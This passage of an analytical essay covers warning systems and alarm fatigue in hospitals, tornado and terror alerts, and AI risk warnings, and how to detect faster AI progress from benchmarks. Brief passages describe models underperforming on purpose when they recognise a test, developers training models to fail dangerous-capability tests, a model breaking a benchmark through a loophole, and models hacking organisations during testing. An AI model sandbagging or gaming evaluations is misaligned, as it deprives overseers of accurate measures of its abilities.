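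Other work treats nurses' behaviour as evidence. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses to rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale, and found that worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient also tend to check on them more often and add comments to the record, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* notes that colleagues rarely read these comments. The CONCERN system uses the extra checks and comments as signs of worry, without asking nurses for a rating, and turns them into a risk score that the whole team can see.

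*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* describes the design of a year-long cluster randomised trial of the CONCERN system at two sites. The trial's outcomes include deaths, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and length of stay. Measuring these is more useful than measuring accuracy alone, because a score that mostly reflects nurses' worry could be very accurate without giving those nurses any new information.

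### What separated success from failure

Nobody has run a trial that varied these systems' features one at a time, so any explanation for their different results is partly a guess. The clearest lesson is that a hospital should test a score on its own patients before relying on it. Epic's first model was in use at hundreds of hospitals before outside tests appeared, and in those tests the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

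The response matters as much as the prediction. MERIT gave staff clear criteria and a team to call, but left each hospital to keep staff aware of them once the trial period began. The team never saw most of the patients who went on to need intensive care. The Kaiser Permanente hospitals assigned particular nurses to review every alert. NEWS2 also specifies who should respond to each total, but Birmingham might not have had enough of those people. A rule that needs nearly eight extra clinicians for every 100 beds will probably fail however good the score is, because staff will have to start ignoring it.

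### What could transfer to monitoring AI

Graded responses are the easiest feature for AI developers to borrow, because they need no new science. In the chemical plant experiments, students treated the weakest level of alert almost as if there were no alert. NEWS2 reduces the risk of weak alerts being ignored by attaching a specific task to every level, including the lowest. It also requires more frequent measurement as a patient's total score rises, and an AI developer could similarly test a model more often during training once early results look unusual. Some developers' capability thresholds already attach extra safeguards to certain levels of ability, but few people outside a company can check whether it has enough staff to carry out the safeguards it promised.

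Evaluators could also add up weak signs. A model might do slightly better than expected at finding software flaws, writing attacks, moving through a network and working for long periods without help. No single gain would be alarming, but together they might let the model complete an attack that earlier models could not.

A simple total could mislead, though, because it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. If an attack needs all those abilities, a model that lacks one will fail, whatever its total. Evaluators might do better to add up points only within groups of related skills and require a minimum in each group.

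Alerts based on a change in score are harder to adapt to AI. Scott and colleagues describe a hospital in Taiwan whose computers alerted staff when a patient's NEWS reached 7 or rose above the highest of the previous three scores. The second trigger works because a stable patient's score should stay roughly level. Leading AI models normally score higher than the ones before them, so the same rule would trigger an alert at almost every major release. An AI version would have to compare each model with the trend, as a CUSUM does, instead of with past scores.

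Developers might also try to improve the score without reducing the danger. In hospitals, the worry was that staff would give patients too much oxygen because the chart made low saturation look bad. A company that wants to release a model could deliberately train it to do badly on the tests that count towards the score.

The main obstacle is that AI evaluators have very few disasters to learn from. The designers of NEWS could check their points against almost 200,000 sets of vital signs, knowing what had happened to each patient within a day. Even with 580 events, Pankhurst and colleagues could only say that the sensitivity at a cut-off of 5 was probably between 42% and 50%. If a score for AI had caught two of five serious incidents, the same kind of interval would run from 5% to 85%, which is too wide to show whether the score works.

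For now, evaluators could use quick, cheap tests to fit a score that predicts a more common substitute for harm, such as a model completing a difficult simulated attack. The score would help them decide where to spend their time, but it would predict test results rather than harm. A similar difference mattered for Epic's first model, which looked considerably better when the company judged it against billing codes than when doctors and researchers judged it against the illness.

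## Field studies of repeated public warnings, from tornadoes to AI

Unlike nurses, who have to answer alarms as part of their job, members of the public can ignore a warning without explaining themselves to anyone, and they often never find out whether it was right. Researchers have studied public responses to warnings most closely with tornadoes in the United States. When National Weather Service forecasters believe that a tornado is forming or has formed, they issue a warning for a particular area and period, and advise most people there to take shelter immediately. They issue warnings for about seven in ten tornadoes, but about three quarters of their warnings are false alarms.

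Forecasters call the share of warnings that turn out to be false the false alarm ratio, which equals one minus the positive predictive value. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people responded slowly to warnings that were right only 25% of the time. Researchers disagree about whether people respond the same way to tornado warnings.

### Four studies of tornado warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Similar tornadoes did more harm in areas with a high false alarm ratio, as we would expect if frequent false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

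Three later studies used surveys. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, asked people how accurate they thought tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the National Weather Service and how they would respond to a hypothetical warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, completed 804 telephone interviews about real events, calling households within about a month of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys in 2016 with 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states.

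| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual local ratio | Deaths and injuries | A ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Stated response to a hypothetical warning | People who thought warnings less accurate trusted forecasters less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would act |
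| Trainor and colleagues | Actual county ratio over three years | Reported action in a recent event | A ratio ten points higher went with 18% lower odds of acting |
| | Perceived frequency | Same | No significant effect |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual county ratio over five years | Reported action after a past warning | No significant effect |
| | Perceived frequency | Same | A rating ten points higher went with 8% higher odds of acting |

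If 70% of people would otherwise act, an 18% fall in the odds lowers that share only to about 66%. Having an emergency plan made more difference, as households without one had 54% lower odds of acting. False alarms had a larger effect on sheltering, where a false-alarm ratio ten points higher went with 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because people's beliefs about how often false alarms occur bear little relation to the actual rate. People in the first two surveys by Lim and colleagues estimated their local false alarm ratio at 39% on average, while the average in their counties was 87%. The correlation between the estimated and actual ratios was practically zero. Trainor and colleagues asked people to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, and 65% answered 1 or 2, although most of the areas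 had a ratio above 50%.

The National Weather Service doesn't announce when a warning turns out to be false, so people have to judge for themselves. They also define "false alarm" differently. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of people described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, and 35% described a warning with no good cause, which for some meant a lie. Another 7% were thinking of siren tests or faults. If a tornado hits the next town, the warning counts as a success for the forecaster, but a family who spent the evening in the basement may see it as a false alarm. An AI evaluator could likewise have an excellent record that hardly anyone knows about.

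Surprisingly, people who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act. People who take shelter every time may notice more of the occasions when they didn't need to. The survey questions may also have measured something other than perceived false alarms. Ratings of how often false alarms occurred should fall as ratings of alert accuracy rise, but the two were almost unrelated, and high ratings on either went with more action. Perhaps people who pay attention to tornado warnings gave higher ratings. Lim and colleagues also cite a survey of Nebraska students in which those who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

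The conflict over the actual ratio is harder to explain. The standard errors published by Lim and colleagues imply that a ratio ten points higher could plausibly lower the odds of acting by 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, but not by the 18% that Trainor and colleagues found. Too little data therefore can't be the only reason Lim and colleagues didn't detect an effect, and at least one of the two estimates is probably misleading.

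There are reasons to doubt both. The 804 people whom Trainor and colleagues interviewed lived in only 17 places, so a few unusual places could have produced the result. In Denver and Tulsa, the event that prompted the interviews was a false alarm, and the local false-alarm ratio included that year's warnings. People there may have done less because they saw no tornado, and the model didn't adjust for the strength of the storm. Only 11% of the telephone numbers led to an interview, and nearly a third of respondents were over 65. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the finding.

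Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of a past tornado and counted both taking shelter and collecting supplies as protective action. Their county ratios were also noisy. The average county had only 12 or 13 warnings in five years, so one tornado more or fewer would change its ratio by about eight percentage points. Such noise makes a real effect look smaller.

The death figures deserve more weight than either survey because they don't depend on what people remember or choose to report. But they are indirect evidence, since nobody observed whether the people who died had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also have fewer good shelters or differ in other ways that the model doesn't capture.

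The choice between these studies affects where forecasters should set their criterion for issuing a warning. Simmons and Sutter estimate that false alarms and shorter notice increase deaths to a similar extent, so the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning. If false alarms do lead to later deaths, that advice leaves out part of the harm they cause.

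### Floods, fires and air raids

Evidence from other hazards is also mixed. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* surveyed 419 residents of Chiba, Japan, after a tropical storm in 2023. Residents who had thought before the storm that false alarms were common were not significantly less likely to protect themselves. But the sample was so small that the survey could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the tornado interviews.

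Mobile phone records don't rely on people's memories. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2026), in *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, followed 580,000 devices during the February 2024 wildfires in Valparaíso, Chile. The number of connected devices fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first evacuation messages. Later messages had less effect, possibly because of fatigue. But the effect would shrink even if everyone trusted every message, because fewer people would be left to evacuate.

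Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied a much longer series of more than 3,000 alerts, with data from 17 million devices, or 60% of Ukraine's connected population. People moved quickly after alerts, but the response weakened over time. This is the clearest evidence that a large population can respond less to repeated official alerts about a deadly threat. It doesn't show that false alarms were the cause. People may also have become used to the danger, or decided they couldn't keep interrupting their work and sleep.

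### The colour-coded terrorism scale

Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System, a scale of five colours that ran from green to red. The scale started at yellow, the middle level, and never went lower. Officials raised it eight times, usually to orange:

| Raised | Applied to | Lowered after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 days |
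| 7 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 days |
| 17 March 2003 | Whole country | 30 days |
| 20 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 days |
| 21 December 2003 | Whole country | 19 days |
| 1 August 2004 | Finance in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington | 101 days |
| 7 July 2005 | Mass transit | 36 days |
| 10 August 2006 | Flights (red for those from Britain) | Red ended after 3 days; orange stayed |

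The national alert level changed ten times in 16 months and then never again, while passengers flew under an orange alert for more than four years.

Nobody outside the government could tell whether an alert had been right. In February 2003 officials lowered the alert level partly because the period around the end of the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage, had passed. A few quiet weeks could mean that extra security had stopped an attack, that the plotters had postponed it, or that there had never been a plot. People also had little idea what to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) lists vague warnings and a lack of specific protective measures among the problems.

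In 2009 the government gave the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force 60 days to review the scale, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours. It found that the public was at best indifferent to the scale, and that at worst there was a "disturbing lack of public confidence" in it. But the scale had worked reasonably well for police forces, local governments and companies, which had written detailed plans for each level. An alert can therefore lose its meaning for the public while institutions still use it.

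These findings were the panel's judgement, and the panel did not measure whether people had changed their behaviour. Still, it explained convincingly that officials found it easier to raise the alert level than to lower it, because an official who lowers it takes the blame if an attack follows. The panel proposed that an alert end after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. Only two of the eight alerts in the table ended that soon. The panel also wanted officials to tell people what steps to take, and to explain afterwards what had happened to the threat.

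The government replaced its colour-coded terrorism alerts in 2011, according to Brown University's *National Terrorism Advisory System*. Under the new system, each alert about a specific threat has an expected expiry date, which officials can extend, according to Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*.

Some AI warnings, such as a forecast of attacks in the coming months, should also have an expiry date, and so should a temporary pause. A test result is different, because a model that can break into networks doesn't lose that ability after 15 days, although other people's ability to defend themselves may change.

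### Warnings that leaders received and discounted

Officials can also stop heeding warnings. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst intelligence failures more often begin with leaders who discount a warning than with the people who collect information. Leaders do this because the warning conflicts with what they expect or because earlier warnings came to nothing. Betts did not expect more sensitive warning systems to solve this, since they also produce more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive.

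Israel's experience in 1973 fits this argument. In the spring, Israel partly mobilised its forces after signs that Egypt was preparing for war, but no attack came. In October, Israeli intelligence saw Egypt preparing again but judged until the last day that war was unlikely. Egypt and Syria then attacked.

But histories of surprise attacks can't show how often leaders should have believed a warning, because they start with the attacks that happened. Suppose leaders receive 100 warnings, discount 95, and suffer one disaster that one of those 95 had predicted. A historian of the disaster will find an ignored warning, but the leaders may have been right to discount the other 94. Whether they should have acted on all 95 depends on the costs in the earlier criterion formula. Betts's argument is a better reason to check how officials handle warnings than to believe every warning.

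### A record of AI warnings

Warnings about AI are older than the industry. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans, as Veiga recounts. Recent warnings are more specific, but they make several kinds of claim:

| Date | Warning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | OpenAI withholds the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in case people use it for fake news, impersonation or spam | Precaution |
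| March 2023 | An open letter asks laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Precaution |
| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Call for precaution, with no date |
| 2023 | The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton expects AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years | Forecast |
| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models hacked other organisations during testing | Report of incidents in tests |
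| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that its Astra model has reached the Critical level | Precaution |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI declares that Astra has reached it | Report of tests |
| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei says a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet in 6 to 12 months without more work on safeguards | Conditional forecast |
| Early November 2026 | The head of Britain's NCSC warns of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months | Forecast |

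People often list GPT-2 as the first false alarm about AI. In February 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full model, but it did not predict a disaster. It called the delay an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A precaution should be judged by whether the risk at the time justified the drawbacks, which in this case meant that other researchers could not study the full model for nine months.

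The reports of July 2026 describe events that had already happened, so checking them doesn't require waiting to see whether a warning comes true. Veiga writes that three Anthropic models hacked into three organisations, and that a combination of OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The remaining dispute is about what these events imply, since people had disabled some of the models' guardrails.

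None of the three forecasts in the table has yet passed its deadline. Hinton's range runs to 2043 and Amodei's to September 2027. Most of the nine entries did not predict imminent catastrophe, and counting them all as if they did would make the table look like a long run of failures.

### Crying wolf and advertising

The charge that AI safety advocates cry wolf rests on a series of warnings rather than any one forecast. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount the predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo compared fears about AI with earlier fears about trains and electricity. On this view, the public has heard that GPT-2, GPT-4 and their successors were dangerous, has used them without obvious disaster, and has sensibly concluded that such warnings can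 be discounted.

Other critics say that talk of danger advertises a powerful product. They said this about GPT-2, and again in 2026 about Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. This is an argument about motive, so it can't establish whether a particular claim is true.

Defenders reply that many of the warnings concerned later systems or depended on a condition. Neither the 2023 letter nor the statement on extinction gave a date for a catastrophe, and asking for a rule isn't the same as predicting disaster without it, just as buying fire insurance isn't the same as predicting a fire. Preventive work can also hide a real danger. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the problem had never been serious.

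The reply is right about what most of the statements said, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because some advocates did set their thresholds too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, proposed strict controls on models trained with at least 10^23 operations, a class that it said could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers had already released models above that threshold, so it would have flagged systems in ordinary use.

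A warning with no date and no named event also can't build a good record, because nothing could count as a success. The fact that it hasn't been proved wrong doesn't show that it was right. The terrorism panel's advice to report back after each alert would help. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2 when it published what it had learned about misuse. A company that issues a forecast could state in advance what would count against the forecast, then publish the result even if it is embarrassing.

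### Looking for AI warning fatigue

If repeated warnings were wearing down public concern about AI, surveys that ask the same question every year should show concern falling. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked US adults whether they feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% |
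| 2022 | 38% |
| 2023 | 52% |
| 2024 | 51% |
| 2025 | 50% |

Concern about AI jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT's release and in the year of the open letters, and then stayed almost level. These figures are hard to reconcile with strong warning fatigue, but weaker fatigue is still possible, since bad experiences with AI products or fears about jobs could have raised concern while the warnings lost some of their effect.

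Concern was also high in 2026. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These are single readings of different questions, so they can't be combined with Pew's series to show a trend. The September poll may also have captured a temporary peak, because the headline of Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, suggests that warnings from inside the industry were prominent news that month.

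Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning better than polls can. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained greater. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction reduces concern about other harms. The experiments provide little evidence about fatigue, because participants did not read a long series of warnings and then learn that some had been wrong.

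All of this evidence concerns what people say they feel, and the earlier studies suggest that this may not predict what they will do. Hess and Breznitz found that people could become calmer without any change in the danger they expected. In the tornado interviews, the actual false-alarm ratio predicted who acted, but beliefs about false alarms did not. People who tell pollsters that AI threatens humanity may likewise ignore practical warnings, such as notices to update their phones.

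Whether a government passes a law after an AI warning is not good evidence about fatigue. A government may fail to act because it has stopped believing such warnings, but also because companies lobby against a rule, ministers disagree about the remedy or the responsible agency lacks staff. Officials may also act while the public is indifferent, as American police forces did when they planned around the colour scale.

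No study appears to have measured whether repeated AI warnings make officials slower to respond to later ones or change how the public behaves. Researchers could fairly easily test the effect on the public by showing people a series of AI warnings, telling one group that most came true and another that most did not, and then seeing who takes a small precaution that requires some money or effort after the next warning. A third group that never learns the outcomes would be closest to real life.

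Officials are harder to study, but cybersecurity agencies could start with records that some organisations already keep. They could measure how long organisations take to install an urgent patch after each official alert, and check whether that time grows after alerts that led to nothing. They would have to allow for workload, as in the hospital studies. After a year with a record number of patches, an IT team may fully believe a warning but respond slowly because it has several hundred other patches to install first.

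## Statistical studies: finding a break in the trend of AI progress

Unlike most public warnings about AI, test results provide something to score. If progress has sped up, the scores that developers and evaluators have published over the past few years should show a change of slope. But each benchmark covers only a short part of that history, because early models score close to zero on it and it often saturates within a year or two.

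### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined these short records into one long one. They gave each model a capability *C*, gave each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, one more unit of capability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%. A small gain near the top of an old benchmark can therefore represent as much progress as a large gain in the middle of a new one.

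With the formula, we can also compare models that never took the same test. Suppose tests X and Y both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on X, and model B scores 50% on Y. Model C takes both tests, and scores 50% on X and 27% on Y. If we set X's difficulty at 0, C's capability is 0 and A's is 1. C's score on Y then puts Y's difficulty at 1, so B's capability is 1, the same as A's, even though B scored 23 percentage points lower.

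Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks all at once, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predicted scores closest to the real ones. The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't force progress to be steady. The best models improved by about 0.55 units of capability a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI, the research organisation where most of the team worked, publishes an updated version of the scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The ECI uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

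The units of these scores are less trustworthy than degrees of temperature. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same increase in ability. Lewis accepts that a higher-scoring model is probably better, but not that the score shows how much better.

Whether a trend changes slope can depend on the scale used to measure progress. Suppose that five successive models can complete tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Progress is speeding up when measured in hours, because each gain is twice the last, but it is steady when measured in doublings, because each model gains exactly one. Evaluators therefore need to choose a scale before they look for a break, and a break that appears on several scales is more convincing than one that appears on a single scale.

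### A detector and its error rates

Ho and colleagues also built a detector for faster progress. It fits two straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time, one before a breakpoint and one after, using the breakpoint that gives the best fit. It detects an acceleration if the slope ratio, the second slope divided by the first, exceeds a threshold. They used a threshold of 2 for real models.

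They tested the detector on simulated histories, in which they knew whether progress had sped up. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on this delay. When they raised the noise from half the usual level to four times that level, detection took about four times as long on average.

The detector also gave false alarms in an average of 38% of simulated histories with no acceleration, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Two lines can bend to fit random variation, and an automated search for the breakpoint will pick one that makes the bend look large.

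False alarms may also explain why the detector found a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold one, although the theory of change detection implies that large changes should be much quicker to find than small ones. If an alarm often sounds because of noise, some of its early detections are luck, whatever the size of the real change.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and that the detector would catch 90% of real doublings. The 90% is an assumption, since the simulations measured speed of detection instead. With a false alarm rate of 38%, one alarm raises the chance to

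0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 0.9) = 21%.

A second alarm with independent errors would raise it to 38%. The answer depends heavily on the false alarm rate:

| False alarm rate | Chance of a real doubling after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 42% | 82% |
| 38% | 21% | 38% |
| 54% | 16% | 24% |

By the earlier criterion formula, a 21% chance of a real acceleration justifies a response if missing one is at least 3.8 times as bad as responding needlessly. A closer look at the data easily meets that condition, but it is much harder for a new law to meet. The absence of a warning is more informative here, since it lowers the chance from 10% to about 2%.

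Ho and colleagues similarly recommend using the detector to prompt further investigation. They suggest that sequential tests, which include CUSUM, might produce fewer false alarms. Some developers' safety plans set thresholds for the rate of progress, but the detector is too unreliable to show whether progress has crossed one.

The real error rates could be worse, because the simulation shared the method's assumption that each model has a single true capability with bell-shaped noise around it. Real models have uneven skills, and developers tend to improve the same skills at the same time.

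### The break of 2024

On real data, the detector placed a breakpoint in April 2024. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was just below the threshold of 2, so the detector did not raise an alarm. When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

A ratio of 1.95 is almost the same as a ratio of 2, so reporting only "no alarm" leaves out most of the evidence. Publishing the ratio with its uncertainty would be much more useful. The analysis was also done retrospectively in 2025, so it doesn't show that anyone running the detector in 2024 would have noticed the change within three months.

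Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked which best predicted the next six months of scores, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. This guards against the common mistake of choosing a curve for its fit to past data, since a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

They applied the method to four measures: the ECI, the length of software tasks that models can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Progress had sped up on the first three. Two lines described this progress best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

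A one-off jump could also make the estimated breakpoint too early. If the two fitted lines have to meet, the trend must turn upwards before the jump to reach the higher scores after it. This may be one reason Ho and colleagues dated the break to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and cannot use outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break would have been hard to see.

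The three measures that accelerated, out of four, are not independent evidence, because all three lean towards programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct answers automatically. The evidence for a break in 2024 is strong for this kind of work, but Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

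### What can fake or hide a jump

Saturation mostly hides jumps, and errors in a benchmark's answer key can make it saturate below 100%. New benchmarks can exaggerate jumps instead. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models have done well on them yet.

A change of tools can produce a jump in scores without a better model. Evaluators usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and keeps it working through many steps. They also limit how much computing power it may use on each task. Suppose an old model scores 30% with an old scaffold, and a new model scores 50% with a new one. If the old model scores 42% with the new scaffold, the new model accounts for only eight of the 20 points.

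Rerunning the old model is the obvious check, but the other 12 points may still be a real warning, because attackers who can get the same scaffold can do more harm than before. Evaluators should subtract those points when measuring whether models are improving faster, but keep them when judging whether a system has reached a dangerous level.

The choice of benchmarks can change which model seems to have jumped. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software version. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar conflict over Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Outside estimates of its ECI put the model about on trend, but Anthropic's own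 index put it roughly four months ahead.

The long-run trend is less sensitive to this choice. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated pace mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. But this method can't correct for a whole collection that leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

A single result is hard to interpret when there are so few models to compare. Todd gives four possible explanations for Mythos Preview's lead on Anthropic's index. It could have been a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Models could have learned general skills that would also speed up later progress, or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the first two were most likely. If either is right, later models should drift back towards the old trend, which they shouldn't do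 under the other two explanations. The next few releases are therefore better evidence than any further study of Mythos Preview.

Frequent releases can also look like fast progress. If an analyst treats the best score as flat until the next record, a developer that releases four small updates a year will seem ahead of one that releases the same improvement all at once in December. To avoid this, Epoch AI drew a sloping line between records, and still found the acceleration.

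Contamination and training aimed at a particular test both raise scores. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of such training by comparing benchmarks that major developers had publicly reported with ones they had not. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress, but chance could easily explain the difference. Models can also raise their scores by finding loopholes. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break one of Epoch AI's own benchmarks, which uses a board game.

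A model that recognises a test may do worse on purpose, particularly if the test measures a dangerous ability. No statistical method can detect an ability that never appears in the scores. Evaluators have to look for it in other ways, such as by reading the model's written reasoning or training it to do its best on similar tasks.

### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

An earlier dispute over sudden jumps was about how researchers scored models' answers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did little better than guessing, while larger models did far better. They called these abilities "emergent" and pointed out that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

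Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these tasks gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, the sudden jumps turned into steady improvement.

The cause is the same as in the earlier example of a twenty-step attack. In this invented series of models attempting a ten-step task, each model makes half as many errors per step as the one before it, and a run succeeds only if all ten steps do:

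| Accuracy on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.975 | 0.78 |

An evaluator who sees only the right-hand column would think an ability had appeared from almost nothing within three releases. But the left-hand column shows regular progress, from which the evaluator could have predicted most of what followed.

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sharp rise in scores need not mean a sharp change in the model, but the rise may still be important. If an attack needs ten steps to succeed, a victim is safe from a model that completes only nine, so the right-hand column measures the danger. A steady improvement in accuracy can therefore cause a sudden increase in harm.

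The danger may arrive earlier than the right-hand column indicates, because some attackers can try again. A model with 80% accuracy per step completes the task in only 11% of runs, but ten independent attempts give it a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers don't get this benefit if the first failure alerts the defenders.

Evaluators therefore have good reason to record both accuracy per step, which gives earlier notice, and success on the whole task, which shows whether the model has reached a dangerous level. Multiplying accuracy across steps is only a rough guide to when better accuracy per step will lead to success on the whole task, because real steps vary in difficulty and their errors are often linked.

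### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

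A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed on far more or far fewer than half of its attempts at a particular two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It always completed about a third of the tasks near that length, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

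The doubling time for horizons has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

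A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data from early 2026, had already found a pace of about tenfold a year. By this measure, progress in 2026 was much faster than before 2024 but probably did not speed up again during the year. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two estimates. It had also added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, which alone raised the estimated pace.

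The rate of progress is easier to measure than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the normal difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Such an error shifts every model's horizon together, so it hardly affects the slope. Time horizons are therefore better suited to detecting a change of slope than to showing that a model has crossed a particular level, such as 24 hours.

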